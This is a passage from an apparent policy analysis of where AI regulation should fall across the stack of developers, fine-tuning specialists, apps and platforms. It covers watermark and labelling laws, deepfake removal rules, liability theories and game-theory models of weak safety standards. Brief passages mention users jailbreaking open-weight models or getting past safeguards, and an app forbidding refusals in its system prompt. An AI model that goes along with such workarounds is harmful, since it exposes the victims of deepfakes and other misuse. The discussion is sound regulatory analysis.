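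The model's developer can mark the picture in two main ways. It can attach metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture, or add an invisible watermark, a pattern of tiny pixel changes that software can detect. Many companies use a metadata format called Content Credentials, from the industry group C2PA. Its cryptographic signature lets software check who issued the metadata and whether anyone has altered it, but someone can still delete the metadata entirely. A watermark is usually harder to remove, but only software that knows the pattern can find it.

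After that, the mark can disappear at any step. The wrapper may drop it when it processes the picture. The man may lose it by accident. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* shows how this can happen with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, where the download button kept the credentials but a right-click and "Save as" produced a copy without them. The social network may strip metadata to save bandwidth, or read the mark and show nothing. The neighbour may overlook or misunderstand a label.

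### Who must mark and who must show

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, gives providers and deployers separate duties. The provider of a system that generates images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it, and give people a way to detect the mark. A deployer must label any deepfake in a way that people can see or hear. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking.

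The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the word "deepfake" to realistic scenes that could plausibly have happened, so the flooded town hall qualifies but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Under the guidelines, a company that offers an image app under its own name is the provider. The company may use the model developer's mark, but it remains responsible for showing that the mark meets the law. A developer that supplies only the model has no duty under Article 50, though the Commission encourages it to build marks in.

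The man who posted the flood picture has no duty either. The guidelines exempt people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity, even if they spread them on social media. The social network isn't a deployer because it only distributes the picture, so the Commission merely encourages it to preserve the mark. Article 50 therefore requires an invisible mark on the picture but doesn't require anyone to tell the neighbour what the mark means. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks and lists prominent labels as one measure they may adopt.

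California's law covers more of the layers an image passes through. The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) originally applied only to companies that make generators with more than a million monthly users, and to firms that license those generators. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the start to 2 August 2026 and extended the law to platforms, sites that host models, and camera makers.

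| Layer | EU, Article 50 | California |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | No duty for a model alone | Must mark images, video and audio if its own system has over a million monthly users |
| App company | Must mark output and make the mark detectable | Same duty as the developer if it produces a system of that size; otherwise, terms in its supplier's licence |
| Person or firm using the app | Must visibly label deepfakes, unless the use is personal | No duty, but large generators must offer an optional visible label |
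| Site that hosts models | No duty for hosting alone | From January 2027, must not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required marks |
| Social platform | No duty for distribution alone | From January 2027, must look for standard marks, show users what they reveal, and not knowingly strip them |
| Camera maker | No duty | From 2028, must add origin data by default on new devices, where feasible |

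California reaches small wrappers through licence terms. A company that licenses out a large generator must require the customer to keep the system capable of adding invisible marks. If the company learns that a customer has disabled this capability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The EU's transparency rule gives model suppliers no such clear duty to act against a customer. But California's clause refers to keeping the capability, so a customer could argue that it doesn't have to switch the marks on. A wrapper that runs a downloaded model from a small developer may have no such licence terms.

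From January, a large platform would have to show users in California that the flood picture came from an AI system, if the mark survived and followed a widely adopted standard. A company's private watermark might not count. Late amendments to the bill removed several requirements for platforms and camera makers, according to the California Legislature's *AB 853* analysis.

### Marks that stop at the wrapper

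The best evidence about wrappers predates both laws. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators. They asked each for at least two pictures, one of a PhD student and one obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then checked the files with detection software and read each company's documentation for mentions of marks.

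| Type of generator | Tested | Machine-readable mark in at least some images | Automatic visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App uses a named outside model, usually through an API | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App doesn't disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 4 (8%) |

Companies that ran their own models marked images twice as often as the wrappers in the second row, and four times as often as the apps that didn't name their model. But the groups also differ in size and motive. Most of the companies in the first row are large, and some run platforms that they don't want filled with unmarked AI images, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from owning the model.

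Stability AI and OpenAI marked images in their own services, but many apps built on their models produced images without those marks. This is better evidence that marks get lost between layers. The study may have missed some private watermarks, because the researchers could only test for those that had a public detector. Even so, an app company that assumed its supplier had marked the images would often have been wrong.

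Visible labels were rarer, and technical difficulty doesn't seem to be the reason. Five more generators offered a label that users could turn off or that appeared only in the free version, so some companies were in effect charging users to remove it.

### Platforms that don't read or show the mark

Tests have also checked what happens to marked images once they reach platforms. In autumn 2025 the news site Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Google and Meta often failed to label images from their own generators, so owning both layers didn't guarantee that the two worked together. *Platform Transparency Falters* (2025) describes a Washington Post test from the same year that put one AI video on eight platforms. Only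 YouTube disclosed the video's origin, in a notice that was hard to find.

Results had improved by March 2026. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second audit, which used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

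Incompatible formats explain some of the failures. Meta's generator used a metadata field from the IPTC, the news industry's standards body, while OpenAI and Google used Content Credentials. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, Instagram recognised some of the Meta images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. As a result, viewers saw no label even though each company could say it had followed a recognised standard.

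These audits probably overstate how well labels protect people from deception, because the testers used well-known generators and left the marks in place. Someone who wants to pass off a fake flood photo as real can choose a generator that adds no marks, or take a screenshot.

### Detectors since August 2026

Both laws also require generators to offer a way to check an image's origin, which matters when a platform doesn't show it. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a test it ran with the human-rights group WITNESS soon after the laws took effect. The test covered 13 companies that appeared to exceed California's threshold of a million users, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven had no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator.

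California's duty already applied to companies of that size, so the missing detectors look like poor compliance rather than a badly chosen target. The EU result is harder to judge, because systems already on the market had until December to comply. Even if every company complied, the neighbour wouldn't know which generator made the flood picture. In the worst case she would have to try 13 detectors, and a negative result from all of them wouldn't prove the picture was real. The EU wants companies' detection tools to work together, but existing systems have until 2 February 2027 to meet that requirement for watermarks, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*.

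A voluntary EU code of practice published in June 2026 may help. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), it generally requires providers to combine several kinds of mark, so a watermark may survive when a platform strips the metadata. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the part on marking and detection.

Camera makers can also help by marking real photographs. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which each participant judged six news article previews, with or without a label about the image's origin. The labels made images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. This helps publishers with proper records, but people could trust a genuine photograph from a witness's old phone less because it has no label.

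### Why a label needs every layer

A viewer sees a label only if the generator adds a mark, the file keeps it and the platform displays it. If the three steps are independent, the share of AI images that reach viewers with a label is

**L = G × K × P**

If generators mark 80 per cent of images, 80 per cent of marked files keep the mark, and platforms show 50 per cent of the surviving marks, then 32 per cent of images end up with a visible mark. Perfect marking by generators would raise that share only to 40 per cent, while perfect display by platforms would raise it to 64 per cent.

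A rule that covers only generators can therefore cost a lot and change little for viewers. Extending the rule to platforms helps most when they are the weakest step, as the audits suggest they often are. It helps less if most deceptive images come from generators that ignore the rule, because platforms can't read a mark that was never added. Only three of the 40 generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through web and app-store searches had a provider in an EU country, which makes the others harder to police.

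### Sexual images need prevention and removal

Labels do little for a person whose face appears in a fake sexual image, since the image humiliates them even if every viewer knows it is fake. Legislators have therefore turned to removal requirements and bans. The United States and the EU started at different layers.

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms that carry users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. Section 230 blocked California's duty to remove election deepfakes, but Congress can create such a duty itself.

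The Act works even if nobody can identify the generator, because the victim only has to find the image and report it. But by then other people may have seen and saved it. As with California's blocked law, a short deadline encourages platforms to delete too much, and the Act protects them if they remove lawful material in good faith. The removal duty also does nothing about an app that makes sexual images on request, as long as the images stay off the platforms the Act covers.

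The EU's new prohibition, agreed after the outrage over Grok's images, applies to the systems that make them. It has covered realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* notes that systems already on the market get no exemption. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes three ways to break the rule:

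- a provider markets a system for making such material;
- a provider markets a system without reasonable measures to prevent it; or
- a deployer uses a system to make it.

The second route covers general-purpose image generators as well as "nudifier" apps. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), this route applies when a system's features make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. The provider must have adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people report. Paul Weiss lists possible safeguards, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and checking both requests and finished images. A provider would probably not be in breach if one user got past good safeguards once, but it might be if it failed to fix a trick that works every time.

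Open-weight models are a harder case because users can remove their safeguards. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written before the final text, that careful providers shouldn't be liable when other people misuse or jailbreak their systems. The adopted test partly meets this concern because it depends on whether safeguards were reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether adding one of the small deepfake variants found on hosting sites is a "significant technical modification". If it is, the original provider may escape the ban, and regulators would have to pursue whoever made the variant or offered it in an app.

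The ban also has little direct effect on private users. They aren't deployers under the AI Act, so a man who uses AI at home to make a sexual image of a colleague falls outside the third route. Criminal law has to cover his conduct, and a platform has to deal with the image if he posts it.

The American and European rules would complement each other if one country had both. Suppose a generator's safeguards stop 80 per cent of attempts to make and post a sexual image, and platforms remove 60 per cent of the images that get through. Then 8 per cent of attempts would leave an image online, compared with 20 per cent with the safeguards alone. Each measure helps even when the other fails, whereas a label works only if every step does. Removal is worth less than prevention because it comes after the image has appeared.

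### Duplicated costs and reliance on others

The gain from covering several layers can disappear if one company relaxes its safeguards because another also has a duty. If the generator in the example stopped only 50 per cent of attempts because it expected platforms to remove the rest, 20 per cent of the images would again stay online, and the platforms' work would have brought no overall gain. The EU's test guards against this because a provider can't defend weak safeguards by saying that a platform will remove the images.

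California's labelling law is more vulnerable because several of its duties depend on what a company knows. A company that provides an image generator must revoke a customer's licence if it knows the customer has disabled marking. A hosting site must not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the required marks, and a platform must not knowingly strip them. These knowledge requirements protect companies from punishment for accidents, but they give each company a reason not to check. A duty to test a sample would weaken that incentive.

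Wider coverage also duplicates work. If 200 companies build apps on one image model and each spends $5,000 on a marking tool, together they spend $1 million on something the model developer might build once for much less. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most of the apps that named an outside model relied on Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. The researchers favour building robust marks into the model and enforcing them through licences. That would reduce the burden on small firms and make the marks harder to remove, though someone with the weights could still try to train them out. App companies would mainly need to check that the mark survives in their own product.

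Overlapping rules from different governments have burdened companies less than they might have. The chairs of the European group on marking say its rules align with California's, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, a statement published by the California State Senate. A company can therefore use much of the same technology for both, although the EU rules also cover text and have no minimum number of users. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that Washington State has adopted the same requirements on origin data as California and Utah.

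California's penalties may be too small to change a large company's choices. The fine is $5,000 per violation per day, so a platform that ignored one duty for a year could owe about $1.8 million. The EU can fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking its transparency rules. Checking compliance doesn't have to be expensive, since Indicator's second audit used just over 200 images and videos. If regulators required generators and platforms to run such tests together and publish the results, companies would find it harder to blame each other for missing labels.

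## How can a regulator choose the right layer and keep up when the risk moves?

Rules cost money at every layer they apply to, so a regulator can't cover the whole stack for every risk and has to decide which company should act. Scholars of internet law, accident law and financial fraud have proposed ways to make that choice, and regulators can test these methods on AI.

### Acting where the problem arises

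Solum and Chung (2004) argue in *The Layers Principle* that internet law should respect the way engineers built the network. They count six layers, with content at the top, applications and the protocols that split up and route data in the middle, and cables and satellite links at the bottom. They say lawmakers should directly regulate at or near the layer where they want an effect.

Their main reason is that rules aimed at a layer far from the problem block too much and still miss some of their target. A country that cut its internet cables to keep out pornography would also lose baseball scores and scholarly papers, while determined users would still get through by telephone or satellite. *The Layers Principle* also discusses a Pennsylvania law that led internet providers to block child abuse sites by their numerical addresses, which many unrelated sites can share. A federal court struck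 the law down in 2004, finding that providers had blocked more than 1.1 million innocent sites while trying to block fewer than 400.

Export controls on AI chips restrict medical research as well as weapons work. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that controls near the bottom of the stack suit harms that anyone can recognise without context, such as child abuse images. Rules nearer the user suit harms that depend on context, but they require someone to monitor individual uses.

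Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, praised a draft of the paper in 2003 but considered layering only a rule of thumb. In Princeton CITP's *Layers*, he gives the counterexample of network address translation, which lets many devices share one internet address. This useful and widespread technique breaks the separation between layers, so a regulator who applied the layering principle strictly could justify banning it.

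Yoo adds in *Protocol Layering and Internet Policy* that boundaries between layers let engineers change one layer without disturbing the others, but also keep each layer from making full use of the technology beneath it. Yoo worries more that a law built on today's layers could prevent those layers from changing. An AI law that required a fixed boundary between model and harness might stop a company from training the two together, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5.

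The layers of an AI system also aren't as cleanly separated as the principle assumes. The copies of GPT-4o trained on insecure code misbehaved mostly when a coding prompt was added, so the problem came from more than one layer. The principle helps rule out distant layers, such as holding a chip maker responsible for a bad diet plan, but is less helpful for choosing between adjacent ones, such as the tutoring specialist and the homework company.

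### Finding the cheapest remedy

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Liability should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider". In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff described this party as the one best placed to compare those two costs and act on the comparison, so being able to act cheaply is not enough if a company can't see the danger.

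Curl and Rozenshtein apply the idea to AI in broad terms. They suggest that developers and the companies deploying their models are best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, and that deliberate misuse may call for focusing on the user. For material that is harmful in any context, they would consider making everyone in the production chain liable for the whole harm.

The cheapest remedy can also depend on how many products share a fault. Suppose the tutoring specialist could correct its over-obliging model for $20,000, while each app company that uses the model could add a filter for $500. For ten companies, the filters would be the better choice, at $5,000 in total. For more than 40, the specialist should correct the model. This assumes that both remedies work equally well, which they may not. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce its flattery but still had to replace the model.

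Calabresi recognised that a poor choice of target does less damage if the parties can bargain easily. If the law held a hundred app companies responsible, they could jointly pay the specialist to correct its model, but each would prefer the others to pay. If the model is open-weight, the companies may have no contract with its developer, and the developer can't correct the copies they already hold. Lawmakers therefore have more reason to choose the target carefully when a product depends on downloaded weights.

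### When to make a gatekeeper responsible

A gatekeeper is someone who did not commit the wrong but could have prevented it, such as an accountant who checks a dishonest client's books. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should make such a person liable. He sets four conditions:

- ordinary penalties do not deter the wrongdoers enough;
- gatekeepers do not already have enough reason to stop them;
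- gatekeepers can stop them reliably, even if the wrongdoers look for another gatekeeper; and
- the law can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

OpenAI acted as a gatekeeper when it suspended FoloToy, the maker of the talking bear. But it could not reliably stop the conduct, because FoloToy could have switched to another model. Sites that host models meet the condition about detection only when a model's page reveals its harmful purpose.

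Gatekeepers may also avoid looking for wrongdoing. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal for gatekeepers to report suspected wrongdoing by their clients to a regulator. Several duties in California's AI-labelling law begin with knowledge, and a duty that begins with suspicion leaves less room for a "head-in-the-sand" approach. But it would probably produce many mistaken reports, and a model supplier might have to report customers who had done nothing wrong.

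Rory Van Loo argues in *The New Gatekeepers* that having large firms police others helps regulators with little money, but that badly designed duties can give those firms power without accountability. A toymaker that loses access to a model may have no right to an explanation or an appeal. A law that relies on suppliers to cut off customers should therefore require suppliers to provide both.

### Five questions for choosing a target

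Together, the theories suggest five questions for a regulator to ask about each company in the stack:

1. Can it change the harmful behaviour?
2. Can it see the behaviour?
3. What would prevention cost?
4. Can the law reach it?
5. How easily could the activity move to someone the rule does not cover?

The questions about change and sight come from the definition of mismatch, and both the layers principle and Calabresi's test support them. The question about cost comes from Calabresi, and the one about movement comes from Kraakman's condition about other gatekeepers. Reach is a separate question because a company can be the cheapest to regulate on paper and still have no staff or assets in the country.

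Reach includes the chance of catching a company that disobeys. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research which finds that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. A $1 million fine that falls on one offender in a hundred and a $20,000 fine that falls on one in two both cost offenders $10,000 on average, but the smaller fine should deter more people because it is more likely to be imposed. A regulator should therefore favour a target whose compliance it can check.

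The answers will sometimes conflict, and there is no formula for weighing them. The questions also cover each company separately, even though a duty on one can change how much effort another makes.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study that reaction with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions. Their model has a developer, which makes a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. Events happen in a fixed order:

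1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer decides how much to invest.
3. The specialist sees the result and decides how much to add.
4. The two firms divide the revenue from the finished product.

If either firm refuses to take part, both earn nothing. The full model covers performance as well as safety, but safety alone is enough to show the effect.

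Suppose the developer brings the product to safety level A, and the specialist raises it to B. Each firm's cost is the square of what it contributes, so every further improvement costs more than the last. Customers pay an amount equal to B, and the firms split it equally. Their profits are

**Developer: B ÷ 2 − A²**

**Specialist: B ÷ 2 − (B − A)²**

Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25 units of safety, because further safety would cost the firm more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product has 0.50 units of safety, and each firm earns 0.1875.

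Now suppose a law makes the specialist responsible for a minimum safety level of 0.49. This can make the product less safe, even though its safety is already 0.50. The developer can now contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. Going from zero to 0.49 costs the specialist 0.2401 and earns it 0.245, so it stays for a tiny profit. The developer earns 0.245 at no cost, which is more than before, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

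The developer could not have profited from doing this before the law, because a specialist starting from zero would have stopped at 0.25, leaving the developer with only 0.125. The legal minimum guarantees the developer a safer product than the specialist would otherwise have made.

The table applies the same formulas to other standards.

| Minimum standard | Developer contributes | Specialist contributes | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
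|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist alone, 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Specialist alone, 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | Under 0.01 |
| Specialist alone, 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5, finished product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, any minimum standard for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces the product's safety, by up to a quarter. A much stricter standard raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit, so a real firm might leave the market. Suitable standards for both firms double the product's safety and make each firm better off than without regulation.

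The firms could not reach that last result by promising each other to do more, because the specialist moves last and would gain by contributing less than it promised. The developer expects this and holds back too. Regulation helps by making both promises binding.

Renegotiating the revenue split doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain after the regulator announces the 0.49 minimum. The developer ends up with about 88 per cent of the revenue, and safety still falls to 0.49. When the model includes performance as well as safety, they prove that some weak standard on the specialist backfires whenever both firms would invest in both qualities without regulation, given the type of cost they assume. A standard on the developer alone never backfires in their model.

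### What the result depends on

In the model, safety work by the two firms is interchangeable, so the specialist can fill any gap the developer leaves. That is plausible for a filter on diet advice, but much less so for dangerous biology in the original training data, which the specialist can't remove. A specialist that couldn't fill the gap would have to break the law or leave the market, and the developer would lose the revenue, which would give it a reason to keep investing in safety.

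The main analysis also includes only one specialist. If one country regulated tutoring apps, a developer with thousands of customers would gain little by cutting its safety work in response, and it might lose customers elsewhere. The developer would be more tempted to cut if all its large customers faced similar minimum standards. Laufer and colleagues leave competition among several developers or specialists to later research.

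The model assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. If they paid nothing for safety, an unregulated product would have none, and regulation could not reduce it. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and that firms comply. Many AI laws require documents or disclosures and set no minimum level of safety, so the result does not apply to them directly.

Laufer and colleagues assume that a specialist can only add to the developer's safety work. Of their assumptions, this one fits the homework app least well, because the tutoring specialist's fine-tuning removed some of the original model's caution. They acknowledge that fine-tuning can degrade safety and suggest further study. For the homework app, a minimum standard on the specialist might do more good than their analysis implies.

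In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article for general readers in Fast Company Middle East, Laufer compares the problem to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers might then relax their own checks. He notes that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The model is a good reason to ask what the unregulated company will do, but it is not evidence that a particular AI law has backfired.

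### Regulating fine-tuning alone

From the New World's *Towards a Sane Compromise on AI Part 3* recommends regulating AI at a single point, fine-tuning. It places that point just before a product reaches users, when most of the research is finished and the potential for harm increases. It argues that separate rules for chips, data, base models, prompts and distribution would duplicate one another, and that large companies could bear the cost more easily than new ones. It compares these overlapping rules to US environmental reviews, which different agencies conduct under different procedures. It adds that legislators would find a single point easier to understand and oversee.

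The concern about duplication is reasonable, and fine-tuning does shape behaviour, but other steps often follow it before a product reaches users. The homework company writes its system prompt after the specialist has finished, and many apps use a model without any fine-tuning of their own. Rules on fine-tuning would not have covered the prompt change that made Grok talk about South Africa.

The proposal also regulates the specialist and leaves the developer free to do less, which is the structure Laufer and colleagues warn about. A strict enough standard might prevent that, but it could drive out the small firms the proposal aims to protect. One set of forms and one regulator for the whole stack would reduce duplication without putting all the duties on one layer.

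### Two harms from the homework app

The five questions give different answers for the homework app depending on the harm. The table compares help with making a dangerous pathogen to a diet plan unfit for a twelve-year-old.

| Question | Help with a pathogen | Unsuitable diet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | Mainly the original developer, before release | The homework company, and the specialist if fine-tuning caused it |
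| Who can see it? | The developer, and outsiders who test the public weights | The homework company, which has the child's age and the logs |
| What would prevention cost? | Little if the developer filters data before training, much more if it must retrain | Little for a better prompt or filter, more for new fine-tuning |
| Can the law reach them? | Only if the developer does business in the country or has assets there | Usually, through the company or the app store |
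| Can the activity move? | Easily, to another downloadable model | The app can't escape by changing models, but the child can open a general chatbot |

In the pathogen case, the main duty belongs with the original developer, because no later company can filter the original training data. Someone seeking help with a pathogen can still download an unfiltered model from a developer beyond the law's reach. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences where possible, for example by developing vaccines faster, because defences help no matter which model an attacker uses. A regulator that cannot stop the activity from moving beyond its reach has good reason to spend part of its budget on them.

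For the diet plan, the homework company should have the main duty, and the specialist should have a smaller duty to test its tuned model and disclose what it changed. The specialist's duty matters more as more apps use its model. To protect children who switch to a general chatbot, legislators could apply the rule to any service children are likely to use, not just educational apps.

### Definitions by function and powers to amend them

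A trigger based on who uses a service defines the service by its function. Functional definitions, like the 1991 phrase "artificial voice", last longer than those based on a mechanism. They provide less legal certainty, since a company can count FLOP more easily than it can predict whether a court will consider its app likely to attract children. They also burden harmless services near the boundary. A regulator can reduce both problems by publishing examples and answering companies' questions before launch.

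Legislators can instead write a narrower definition and let officials amend it. The UK has done this for AI services. The EU AI Act lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list, but only in areas the list already covers and only if the risk is at least as great as that of existing entries. Education is a covered area, so the Commission could in principle add tutoring systems for young children. Talking toys used for play would be harder to fit into a covered area. The European Parliament and the member states can block an addition but can't rewrite it.

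The power to amend a rule also discourages companies from moving to avoid it, because officials could close the gap before a firm like the hypothetical recorder maker had recovered the cost of switching.

The drawbacks are that a company may spend years developing a product and then find that it has new duties, and that elected legislators have less control over the details. Clear criteria and a fixed notice period, perhaps a year, would make the power more predictable, though long notice gives the risk more time to grow. The power does little good if officials don't use it, and the Commission has been slow to revise its compute threshold.

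### Passing information along the chain

A duty to share information can help no matter which layer causes the next problem. The EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on those models about their abilities and limits. It exempts open-source models that do not pose systemic risk if certain information is public. The developer at the start of the homework chain might therefore owe the specialist no further information.

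A more useful duty for the homework app would require the specialist and the homework company to share information with each other. The specialist would tell app companies which base model it used, what its fine-tuning rewarded, which faults it had found and when it changed the model. The homework company would report harmful answers to the specialist after removing children's personal details.

This duty creates little legal uncertainty, because the law can list what each notice must contain. The burden falls mostly on the recipients. Suppose the specialist updates its model monthly and spends two hours on each notice, or 24 hours a year. If 200 app companies each spend an hour reading and testing after every notice, together they spend 2,400 hours a year. The law should therefore require notices only for changes likely to affect the model's behaviour, though the specialist would then have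 to judge which changes those are. The duty also doesn't oblige anyone to correct a fault.

### The EU's new product liability directive

Liability law gives companies a reason to act on what they learn. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can therefore claim compensation without proving carelessness, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

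The directive can reach several layers at once. The maker of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that caused the product's defect. A firm also counts as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market. A change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk in a way the original maker did not foresee. This test does not depend on computing power, so it could cover the tutoring specialist's 19 hours of fine-tuning.

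If more than one company is liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A parent would not have to work out how to divide the fault between the homework company and the specialist. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if a company refuses. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. This would help a parent, who can't inspect the tuned weights, the prompt or the logs.

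Online marketplaces can also be liable if they lead an ordinary consumer to think that they or a trader under their control supplied the product. Martin's *A Gatekeeper Approach to Product Liability for Amazon* (2021) describes how Amazon routinely avoided strict liability in the United States for other sellers' defective goods because its business model did not fit the legal definitions of "seller" or "distributor". Martin proposes treating Amazon as a gatekeeper instead.

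The directive has gaps that matter for the homework app. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and lawyers could argue about whether a large company's free release qualifies. Its recitals also state that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The homework company could compare its diet plan to that tip. A parent could answer that the fault lay in the software, which wrote the plan for a child whose age the company had recorded. No court has yet settled this question for AI.

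The law will therefore be uncertain for some years, while national courts decide what counts as a defect in a system that answers differently each time. Companies will have to pay for insurance and better records, which will burden a five-person firm more than a large developer. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination, so it would not help a job applicant rejected by biased software. Curl and Rozenshtein add that systems based on lawsuits tend to undercompensate people who can't afford lawyers. Liability also begins only after someone has been harmed, which makes it a supplement to duties on testing and design.

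### China's separate procedures for models and apps

China checks models and apps before the public can use them, with a lighter procedure for apps that only call an approved model. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The company files the results with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The accompanying technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 95 per cent on a list of questions the model should not answer.

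An app that directly calls a filed model, such as through an API, can instead register with a local office. The app must display the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, the regulator had counted 302 filed services and 105 apps registered that year. These procedures also serve political censorship, because the tests cover content the government considers a threat to its rule. A democratic country could copy the division between models and apps without copying those tests.

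Under such a system, the tutoring specialist would probably have to file its tuned model before the homework company could use the simpler procedure. The system would therefore cover the specialist, which compute thresholds and most rules on use miss. Parents and officials could also use the displayed filing number to find out which model the app used, information Cursor did not disclose when it launched Composer 2.

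Companies know before launch which procedure applies to them, though not always how officials will judge the answers. Filing is a heavy burden because a delay can keep a product off the market for months, and a small firm may need help to prepare the tests. Registration is less of a burden because the app company relies on the model's earlier assessment. That reliance is also a weakness, since the homework company could register an app built on a cautious model and then forbid refusals in its system prompt, and the app would still display the same filing number.
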